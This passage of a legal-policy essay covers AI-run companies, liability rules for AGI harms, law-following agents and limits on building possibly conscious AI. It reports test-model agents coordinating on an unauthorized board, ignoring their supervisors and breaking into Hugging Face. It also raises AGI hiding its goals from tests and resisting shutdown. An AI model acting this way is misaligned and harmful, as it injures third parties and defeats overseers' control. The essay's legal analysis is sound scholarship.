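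Others besides Delaware want such a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AIs, so that courts can identify which AI caused a harm. It also reports that Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. LoPucki's concern about competition for registrations becomes more serious if several places offer such companies, because a strict regulator could lose business to a lenient one.

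### Whether the liability shield would work

Courts occasionally hold the members of an ordinary LLC liable because the company was merely their instrument. The draft would block that argument if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

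*Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports the opposite doubt from Ann Lipton, also a law professor, who questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection.

The draft's wording partly supports that doubt. A member would remain liable for its own conduct, so a victim could allege that the member had chosen or trained the agent carelessly. The member would also lose the liability shield if it used the AIC for a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include conduct the member merely should have known was illegal.

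The duty to keep an AIC adequately capitalized could weaken the liability shield even more. The member would have to add money as necessary, and a creditor could enforce that duty. If an AIC with $10 million owed a victim $100 million, the victim could argue that the member must supply the other $90 million. A court might reject this reading because it would leave very little of the shield. Even if the victim won, the member might be an LLC with too little money to pay.

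On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the proposal. TechSpot reports that he asked about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The letter has no legal effect on its own, but such a federal law could end the plan.

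### One business split into many companies

If the liability shield does protect owners, they may take too little care. In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. He asks when personhood is compatible with efficient care, meaning that owners spend money on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of harm.

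His first concern is that one business can be cheaply split among many entities. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from his paper. They are based on the assumptions that a failure causes the same harm whichever company it happens in, and that a company pays damages only up to its capital.

| | One company | Ten companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of each company | $10 million | $1 million |
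| Yearly chance that each company fails | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm from one failure | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total expected harm per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total expected payment per year | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The single company has a 1% chance of losing its $10 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. After the split, each company has a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $1,000, or $10,000 for all ten. The public faces the same expected harm as before, but the owner's expected loss has fallen by 90%.

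This changes what the owner will spend on safety. Suppose a test costing $30,000 a year would halve the chance of failure and so prevent $500,000 of expected harm. The test is worth buying. The owner of the single company would buy it, because it would save $50,000 in expected payments, but the owner of the ten companies would save only $5,000 and would not buy it.

A minimum capital requirement of $1 million per company would not prevent this split. A $10 million minimum would prevent it, or at least make it very expensive, but would also exclude many small, harmless businesses. Zucca adds that the split need not be extreme, because companies that each contain a few AI units still keep most of the liability shield.

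Delaware's sandbox would slow down an owner who wanted several AICs, because each new service would need its own application and the committee could refuse ten that were nearly identical. But the Delaware General Assembly's draft has no rule that combines the liabilities of AICs with the same owner. The committee would probably lose its control if the AIC became an ordinary type of company, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the trial goes well. Delaware would then collect $1,000 a year from each company, or $10,000 from an owner with ten.

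### One defect in many companies

Insurance usually works because accidents happen at different times. If the ten companies fail independently, a shared fund of $100 million could pay for any one failure in full, and two failures in the same year would be very unlikely.

Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. Suppose the only danger in the illustration is a defect with a 0.1% chance each year of making all ten companies fail together. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but it now comes as a single disaster costing $1 billion. The shared fund would cover 10% of that, and the companies' own capital would cover 1%.

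The company that trained the model is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca finds that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments, and so has less reason to check whether borrowers can pay. An AI developer similarly passes on the risk of its model, but some of that risk falls on victims who never agreed to take it and could not set a price for it.

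Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm from its defects. By comparison, regulators require lenders to keep at least 5% of the risk in a securitization. Zucca acknowledges that this rule serves a different purpose, so the comparison shows only how far existing practice is from what he recommends.

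### Capital rules and rare failures

A regulator might try to solve the problem by making AI companies hold more capital. One model is the 99.5% rule in insurance regulation, which requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Zucca warns that such a rule can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

In the illustration, the single company has a 1% chance of failure, which is above the rule's 0.5% threshold, so it would have to hold the full $100 million. Each of the ten smaller companies has only a 0.1% chance, so a regulator who applied the rule to each one separately would require no capital for that risk.

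If the ten companies fail independently, treating them as a group would restore the capital requirement, because the chance that at least one fails is about 1%. Grouping them would not help with the shared defect, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring either way. The rule would therefore ignore the $1 billion disaster, and it would not lower the required capital of a developer that made the disaster half as likely.

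### Zucca's remedies

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still be compatible with efficient care under three conditions. One is that the law combines liability across entities under common control. In the illustration, a victim of one company could then claim against the capital of all ten, which would bring the owner's expected payment back to about $100,000 a year. Courts would need to trace common control through relatives, trusts and foreign companies, which is often difficult.

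Developers would also have to be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. If a defect caused every failure in the illustration, the developer would owe the $90 million per failure that the ten companies could not pay, or about $900,000 a year on average. The developer would then gain more than the companies from preventing the defect. The Delaware draft places these burdens on the AIC and its member and gives the developer no duties of its own.

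Regulators would have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent. Under the 99.5% rule, making the shared defect less likely does not reduce the capital a developer must hold. If the requirement were based on expected harm, halving the chance of the $1 billion disaster would also halve the capital the developer had to hold against it.

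## Duties and liability for harm done by AGI

Zucca would make the developer of a model pay for most of the harm the model's defects cause. Existing law often doesn't require this, and it places no duties on the AI system itself. Legislators and scholars have proposed changes on both points, though the rules for developers are much more advanced.

### A Chinese draft with an article on AGI

Few legislative texts give the makers of AGI duties by name. One exception is a draft AI law for China that six professors and an engineer published in March 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, offered it as a suggestion from scholars, so it has no legal force. (A separate Chinese draft relies on a list of activities that need a permit.)

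Under Article 77, a developer of AGI would have to:

- ensure that the system is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", where value alignment means building a system to pursue the aims and respect the limits that people want;
- assess its safety regularly, in light of its risks and abilities;
- make it more transparent and explainable;
- report the results of the assessments to the government department in charge of AI.

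Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, so a duty to ensure safety, if read literally, would put a developer in breach whenever its AGI misbehaved. Officials would more likely punish developers that hadn't tried to make their AGI safe. The duties to assess and report are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a report exists. But Article 77 doesn't require a developer to stop work if an assessment goes badly. For a serious violation of the law, officials could suspend the company's business and fine it up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

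The draft defines these systems as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in several fields. A note to the English translation explains that the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Many current chatbots fit the definition, which is an advantage because nobody would need to decide whether AGI had arrived.

Under the draft, a victim can ordinarily claim if the company that provided the AI system failed in one of its legal duties. The rule is stricter for "critical AI", which includes systems in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain size. The provider of such a system must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. An AGI would probably count as critical, although the draft leaves the size threshold to later rules. Reversing the burden of proof helps victims because the company holds the training records and test results.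 It would not help the infant injured by the Law Commission's cleaning robot, because the makers could prove that they had been careful.

In serious cases, a victim could also claim punitive damages, which go beyond the actual loss, from a company that knew of a significant safety risk and failed to act. The duty to carry out assessments makes it harder for a company to avoid this liability by not looking for risks.

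The draft encourages insurance without requiring it. A victim could claim directly from the insurer, and from the wrongdoer for any shortfall. The insurer could inspect the company's safety measures, recommend changes, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglected them. This would give insured companies a second inspector, but the most reckless ones might not buy a policy.

The draft's largest gap is its exemption for "AI scientific research activities". A laboratory that trained an AGI and kept it for its own use could claim to be doing research, and Article 77 might then apply only once the laboratory offered the system to others. The draft also exempts free, open-source AI, so a developer could apparently avoid Article 77 by giving its AGI away.

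### How negligence treats an act nobody intended

The Trump administration has chosen to rely mostly on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But courts have set few precedents on who pays for the acts of a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be.

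The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the attackers as parallel copies of advanced models that OpenAI was testing. METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. OpenAI could reply that its test environment met the standards of the time and that nobody had seen so many agents organize themselves before. The next developer would find this harder to argue, because the incident has made such attacks foreseeable. Negligence is therefore hardest to prove for the first victim of each new kind of behavior, and an AGI could invent many new behaviors. American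 and English courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Legislation can make carelessness easier to prove. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal standards agency to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents. A developer that ignored them would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a statutory duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Victims would still have to show the harm was foreseeable.

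A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would instead protect developers of frontier models from some claims. To qualify, a developer must, among other things, publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report when the model is released. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on a Californian proposal argues against relying on such conditions, because laboratories should be asking how to make their systems safe and not just "what boxes they have to check".

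### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 prevents the developer of an AGI from arguing that it is not liable for a computer break-in because the AGI decided to commit it. This matters because an independent decision can break the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. For example, a shop that sells a hammer is not normally liable if the buyer attacks someone with it, because the attack was the buyer's decision.

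Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. In California, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that no one could have foreseen what they did. Both arguments would rest on much the same evidence, so the law's effect depends on how strictly judges distinguish between them.

### Product liability and the search for a defect

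Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

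Strict product liability suits an autonomous act better than negligence does, but a manufacturer can avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect (individual countries may remove this defense). The defense would apply very well to an AGI that concealed its goals from every available test.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for business, so neither Hugging Face nor the furniture maker in the flour example could use it. The directive also doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing.

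The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. Jahangir notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. For now, a European company harmed in that way has to rely on national law, which varies by country.

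The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate rules for developers and deployers. The text on Congress.wiki requires a victim who alleges a defective design to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A worker hurt by a saw can point to a missing blade guard, but someone hurt by a misaligned AGI might have to describe a better way of training it, which even its developer may not know.

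It would be easier to show that the developer should have controlled the AGI better, because an expert can examine a test environment for weaknesses far more easily than a neural network. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the nonprofit Aguirre co-founded, would require courts to consider a model's control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release.

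### Strict liability

Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, where reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

A Rhode Island Senate bill from 2025 would make developers strictly liable for harm their AI systems cause to people who were not using them. It applies if the system's conduct would be a civil wrong or a crime for a human adult, and the user neither intended nor could have expected it. In the furniture maker's case, a human clerk who carelessly entered the wrong weight would be negligent, so the developer would have to pay for the same mistake by its model, however carefully it had trained the model.

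Keep the Future Human reserves strict liability for systems that meet Aguirre's three-trait test. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases, and a judge could order a developer to stop dangerous training before anyone was hurt. Aguirre sees liability as a measure legislators can adopt quickly while they build a licensing system, but he does not think it can prevent large-scale harm by itself.

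The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is more specific. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, and to harm on this scale:

- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months.

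The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from separate ones within twelve months. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously or "unexpectedly or contrary to its design", which goes further than AB 316. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable, and a developer that released its weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Companies that only use the model would be exempt, and contracts requiring them to reimburse the developer would be void. The bill is also an exclusion law because it denies AI legal personhood.

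The bill covers only models capable of causing a catastrophe. This capability is hard to judge in advance but easy to judge in a lawsuit, because by then the model will already have caused a catastrophe. The drafting needs work, however, because several clauses refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. The thresholds also produce odd results. For example, one victim's family could use the Act if 99 other people died, but not if 98 did.

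The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three members of the US House, including one Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors write in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

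A rule on unintended actions needs to specify whose intention counts, because a criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital's computers intends the attack even though the developer does not. Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The table applies these rules to Hugging Face's hypothetical claim, as if each were in force where the company sued.

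| Rule | What the victim must show | Hugging Face's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, with AB 316 | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Possible, but foreseeability is disputable |
| Chinese draft, critical AI | Harm caused by the system; the provider must disprove fault | Doubtful; testing may count as research |
| EU product directive | A defect that harmed an individual | Fails; the victim is a company and the agents were in testing |
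| Rhode Island bill | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human | Probably succeeds |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Fails, unless the harm reached a threshold |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended act against a third party | Probably succeeds |

### Innovation and causation

Critics object that liability would hold back useful AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act, which rests partly on negligence, would set back American AI and the economy. Strict liability is more demanding than negligence. The commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls the risk of holding back useful AI the best argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

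That reply is incomplete, because a developer earns only part of the value its system creates. Suppose a medical AGI produces $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of harm a year, and its developer earns $500 million. Society gains a net $9 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $500 million and withdraw the system. The developer could raise its prices, or the government could subsidize it, but neither would happen automatically. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because few products are worth selling if a realistic estimate of their catastrophic harm exceeds their profits.

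Causation is a harder problem. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third connect it to a customer's accounts, and the harm may depend on all three. Joint and several liability spares the victim from working out each company's share. The victim also doesn't have to identify which of 700 agents did the damage if one developer is liable for all of them. But the victim still has to show that an AI system caused the harm, which may require logs that only the developer holds. Under the catastrophe bill, a family whose claim relies on separate deaths over a year would also have to prove that the developer's models caused 99 other deaths.

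### Harm too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Every AI developer is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, and if the disaster destroyed the courts, there would be no award. The catastrophe bill is weakest on this point because it applies only to the kind of harm that developers are least able to pay for.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that something much worse could have happened. The damages would make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still can.

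In this illustrative example, a flaw in a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion a year. The developer has only $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million a year, and the public bears the other $950 million. The same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage.

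A court would cover the missing $950 million by adding $9.5 billion, which the developer can afford, to the damages for the smaller accident. A 10% chance each year of paying $9.5 billion has an expected cost of $950 million a year.

| Expected yearly cost to the developer | Ordinary damages | With Weil's punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | $50 million | $50 million |
| Smaller accident | $2 million | $952 million |
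| Total | $52 million | $1.002 billion |

Suppose a safety measure costing $100 million a year would halve both risks. Under ordinary damages, it would save the developer $26 million in expected liability, so the developer would not buy it. With the punitive damages, it would save $501 million, equal to the expected harm it prevents.

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, and the Chinese draft requires the wrongdoer to have known of the risk. Weil would drop such requirements because he wants to charge for risk whether or not anyone behaved badly. He would also make liability insurance compulsory, which would give insurers their own reasons to demand safety.

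A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 0.01%, the right award would be about $950 million instead of $9.5 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The Constitution is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and the $9.5 billion award is 475 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant could have caused, which would help justify the award, but nobody has tested that reasoning on this scale.

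A developer could also reduce the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, and halving only the accidents would still save the developer $476 million. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents that share their causes with the catastrophe. But a court can impose these awards only after an accident, so it would never have the chance to do so if a misaligned AGI behaved perfectly until it could overpower people.

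### Duties on the AI itself

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build AI agents to obey the law, even when the user orders otherwise. They worry that agents completely loyal to their users would remove an obstacle to crime. A criminal or a corrupt official now has to find people willing to carry out illegal orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to the police. A law-following agent would help a user win an election, for example, but would refuse to tamper with the votes.

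The proposal treats such an agent as a legal actor, meaning that it has legal duties but may have no rights. American slave states punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them most rights, which shows that such an arrangement is possible and how unjust it can be if the actor has moral status.

A duty on an agent would give courts a standard for judging its conduct. At present, the bakery in the flour example is not vicariously liable for its purchasing agent. If the agent had a duty to take care, a court could find that it had broken that duty and make the bakery or the developer pay. The Rhode Island bill would have a similar effect without giving the agent a duty, by comparing the agent's conduct with a human's.

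Developers would also have to make the duty effective. OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so an agent can know a rule and still break it. A regulator could test agents before release by ordering them to break the law under realistic conditions, but a capable agent might recognize the test.

### Which laws an agent should obey

Much of the law is too vague to program. A duty to take "reasonable care" depends on the circumstances, and lawyers disagree about what many statutes require. Laws also conflict between countries. Some are unjust, so an agent that obeyed every law everywhere might report dissidents to a dictatorship.

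Human employees face the same uncertainty, though, and usually manage by avoiding what is clearly illegal and asking about the rest. An agent could likewise refuse to commit serious crimes, such as fraud or hacking, and consult a human in doubtful cases. A legislature that wanted a workable duty would start with a short list of such crimes. Such a list would leave out many harmful acts, including the careless booking that crushed the furniture, but the developer's liability could cover those.

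A short list would also reduce the risk that agents obey the law too strictly. People tolerate some minor lawbreaking, such as driving slightly over the speed limit in an emergency, and many laws would be oppressive if software enforced them without exception. Unjust laws are a harder problem, since a dictatorship can make peaceful protest a serious crime. Developers would have to decide which legal systems their agents should obey, but governments are unlikely to leave that choice to them.

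### What a sanction would do to software

Law influences people partly through the threat of punishment, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats would deter an AGI with nothing to lose. The agents that companies sell today own nothing, so a fine would not work on them either. Other sanctions are possible:

- Suspension stops an agent from doing more harm, provided that officials can find every copy. The owner bears the cost, so the threat of suspension mainly deters the owner.
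- Retraining changes how the agent behaves, and the developer can install the result on every copy it controls. No human punishment works on thousands of offenders at once. But training against a behavior can also teach a system to hide it.
- A restriction on its work, such as a ban on trading securities, removes an agent from a field where it has proved dangerous and leaves it available elsewhere.

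These measures resemble a product recall more than a punishment, and they can work even if the agent doesn't care what happens to it. They don't compensate the victim, so the maker or user must also be liable. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want to add criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, who, unlike the agent, can be imprisoned.

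If people can still control an AGI, it would be a mistake for a legislature to make the system responsive to punishment by requiring developers to give it a strong interest in its own survival or wealth. An AGI that cares about its survival has a reason to resist being switched off.

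## Limits on building AI that might have moral status

Suspending or retraining an AGI is a simple remedy if the system can't be hurt, but if it can suffer, those measures may harm it, and so may running it at all. A legislature could respond by giving such systems rights, or it could make them a restricted area of development and try to stop anyone from building them.

A system is conscious if it has experiences, and sentient if some of those experiences feel good or bad. According to Butlin and Lappas (2025) in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, the view that sentience is enough for moral status is sometimes called philosophical orthodoxy. It is more controversial whether consciousness without good or bad feelings is enough.

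### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes the strictest proposal, a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

Metzinger begins by noting that about 108 billion people have ever lived. The number of conscious machines could remain zero for centuries, but it could also come to far exceed the number of humans. If those machines suffered, a few million people at most (mainly researchers, legislators and philosophers) would be responsible for the suffering of a much larger population. Metzinger compares this to evolution, which produced nervous systems and with them an enormous amount of animal suffering. He does not want people to cause a second such increase in suffering.

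He adds two moral premises: that people should never risk a large, irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who rejects the second premise might accept the risk for the sake of billions of happy machines.

If a company runs ten million copies of a system that has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 100,000. A one-in-a-million chance spread over 100 billion copies gives the same result, so a large enough population can make almost any remote possibility look urgent. Metzinger avoids this calculation by arguing that nobody can yet estimate the risk and that it is wrong to run an incalculable risk of this size. But he still needs some reason to think the possibility is more than remote.

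Butlin and Lappas cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 suggested a chance of 25% or more that successors to language models would be conscious within a decade. They also describe a study that drew fourteen indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. No AI system it examined had more than a few of these indicators, but the study found that engineers could probably build most of the indicators into AI systems with existing techniques.

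*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's proposed moratorium unsound as formulated and argues that it rests on a category error. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer, the moratorium would protect nobody. But Metzinger claims only that we don't know whether machines can suffer, and he thinks any suffering they had might be very unlike ours.

### What would have to stop

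Under the moratorium, a laboratory trying to build a conscious robot would have to stop, but a company improving a chatbot could continue unless it knew that its work risked creating consciousness.

The moratorium's scope therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "knowingly". A frontier developer that has read Chalmers's estimate arguably knows of the risk already. On that reading, the moratorium would stop much of the AI industry, while on a narrow reading it would stop only a few specialized projects. The wording could also discourage testing, because a company that tested its model for signs of consciousness and found some would have to stop, while a competitor that never tested could carry on. To prevent this, a statute would need to make testing compulsory or cover developers that should have known of the risk.

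Metzinger does offer a way to make the ban more precise. He proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences its states as its own.
- Some of those states are negative, meaning that it wants them to end.
- It cannot recognize these states as representations produced by its own processing, so it cannot distance itself from them.

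Suffering requires several conditions, so an engineer who could reliably block any one of them would make a system unable to suffer. Metzinger proposes a ban until 2050 on deliberately creating a conscious self-model, however simple. Later research could narrow the ban, end it early or justify extending it.

Agarwal and Edelman (2020) look for designs that keep the practical benefits of consciousness without the suffering. One possibility is a system that detects and avoids damage but does not identify with the self that the damage affects. They expect developers to want consciousness because it may help a system learn and control its behavior. Metzinger worries that suffering itself could become commercially attractive, because it motivates a system in a way the system cannot switch off.

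The four conditions are a useful research program but a poor legal test, because they depend heavily on Metzinger's own theory of the self and nobody knows how to check whether a neural network meets the first one.

### Systems whose status is in doubt

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza advise developers to avoid building AI whose moral status is unclear. Their rule permits a spreadsheet, which plainly has no moral status. It would also permit a being with humanlike reason and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering, provided that people treated it as it deserved.

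The rule against building AI systems whose moral status is doubtful is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is giving full rights to a million systems that feel nothing, since people may then sacrifice real human interests to protect them. The other is denying rights to a million systems that have humanlike minds, in which case people may be keeping slaves and killing them when a newer version comes out.

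It is hard to see how anyone could follow the rule and still build a clearly conscious machine, because getting there from a spreadsheet would probably mean building many systems whose consciousness is in doubt. In practice, the rule might stop development before that stage until the science improves, which is close to what Metzinger wants.

A legislature would also need a plan for AI systems of uncertain moral status that someone builds anyway. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers treating them somewhat like dogs or laboratory animals. Deleting one would require a good reason, nobody could abuse one for fun, and experiments would need oversight. He thinks this would be better than no protection and would demand little of humans. But if the systems were persons, the law would still allow people to enslave and kill them in large numbers.

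### Rules for research instead of a ban

Butlin and Lappas rejected Metzinger's moratorium. They argue that research on consciousness could show developers how to build useful systems that are not conscious, how to test for consciousness, and what would cause a conscious system to suffer. They also think conscious AI could arise by accident. The Perceiver, a neural network design from 2021, unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", a mechanism that shares information across a system and that one leading theory associates with consciousness. Its designers were not studying consciousness, so a ban on consciousness research would not have stopped them.

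Their alternative is five principles that organizations would adopt voluntarily and announce in public, or that funders could require:

1. Research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness.
2. An organization should develop a conscious system only if this would contribute significantly to those aims, and with effective safeguards against suffering.
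3. Work should move in small steps, with regular assessments and advice from outside experts.
4. Organizations should publish what they learn, except for details that would help irresponsible people build conscious systems and mistreat them.
5. They should avoid overconfident statements about consciousness.

Butlin and Lappas's fifth principle covers overconfident denials of AI consciousness as well as overconfident claims of it. They object to a chatbot saying it could not possibly be conscious because it is an AI, since many experts disagree. The same objection applies to statutes that declare AI not conscious.

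They want AI companies to adopt these principles even if they have no interest in consciousness. A company that came to believe it had built a conscious system by accident should generally pause and not release it. This is the most demanding part of the proposal, because the system might be its most valuable product. A company under commercial pressure would find it easy to conclude that the evidence was too weak. Butlin and Lappas want independent experts to audit the company's assessments, which would help, but a voluntary principle has no penalty behind it. (Lappas is also affiliated with Conscium, a company that works on AI consciousness and so has an interest in the research continuing.)

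### Designing against consciousness

Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose personhood for AI, recommend neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They call such networks "qualiaphobic", from "qualia", the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience. Hoel argues that this design would make it morally consistent to deny AI systems the rights of persons, because no conscious being would be wronged.

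In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, Hoel (2026) describes three ways to make an AI system less likely to be conscious. Engineers could change or remove parts of a network until the popular theories of consciousness no longer apply to it. They could make its structure more like that of a lookup table, which finds a stored answer for each question and seems about as unlikely to be conscious as any machine could be. Or they could break up any experience the system might have, so that it is not unified.

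Regulating AI by its structure would not require anyone to solve the problem of consciousness first, just as an architect can build with stone without knowing exactly how a fire starts. A regulator could inspect a network's structure more easily than it could find out whether the network has feelings, and a law could set lighter rules for systems with an approved structure.

Hoel aims for systems that no current or future theory could classify as conscious. That is too ambitious, because no one knows what future theories will be. Even current theories disagree, so a change that rules out consciousness under one theory may be irrelevant under another. Designing systems this way could also make them less capable. If Agarwal and Edelman are right that consciousness helps with learning, companies that avoided it would be at a disadvantage, and some would do so only if the law required it. Hoel's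 program is very new, and he still has to develop the techniques.

### AI that only seems conscious

In an essay published in August 2025, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman argued that developers should present AI plainly as AI and avoid features that suggest an inner life. He expected that companies would soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining existing abilities, such as fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have feelings. He saw no evidence that such a system would really be conscious, but he worried that users would believe it was and campaign for AI rights, distracting from the needs of people and animals.

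Butlin and Lappas share some of these concerns. They expect that people who think a system is conscious may trust it more and disclose more to it, and that a movement for AI rights could provoke a backlash. Suleyman's limit is also the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can read what a chatbot tells its users. But it doesn't protect a system that can suffer. If developers train every model not to express distress, they could hide one of the few signs that something is wrong.

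The proposals would treat the same systems quite differently:

| Proposal | Clearly not conscious, but seems to be | Experts disagree | Clearly conscious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium until 2050 | Allowed | Banned if the developer knows of the risk | Banned |
| Rule against debatable status | Allowed if it doesn't mislead users | Avoid | Allowed, with suitable rights |
| Voluntary research principles | Allowed | Only for protective research | Only for protective research, for now |
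| Non-conscious design | Allowed | Redesign | Redesign |
| Limit on appearances | Avoid | Remove the appearance | Remove the appearance |

### Sherman's bill on self-aware AI

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat in the US House, has proposed *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* to address AI that becomes a "creature" with objectives of its own. According to his office, the bill would fund research grants and create a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals, and ways to prevent these traits. The office's description mentions no ban and no duties for developers. Sherman thinks a pause in AI research is unlikely and wants to spend "a few million" dollars on the problem.

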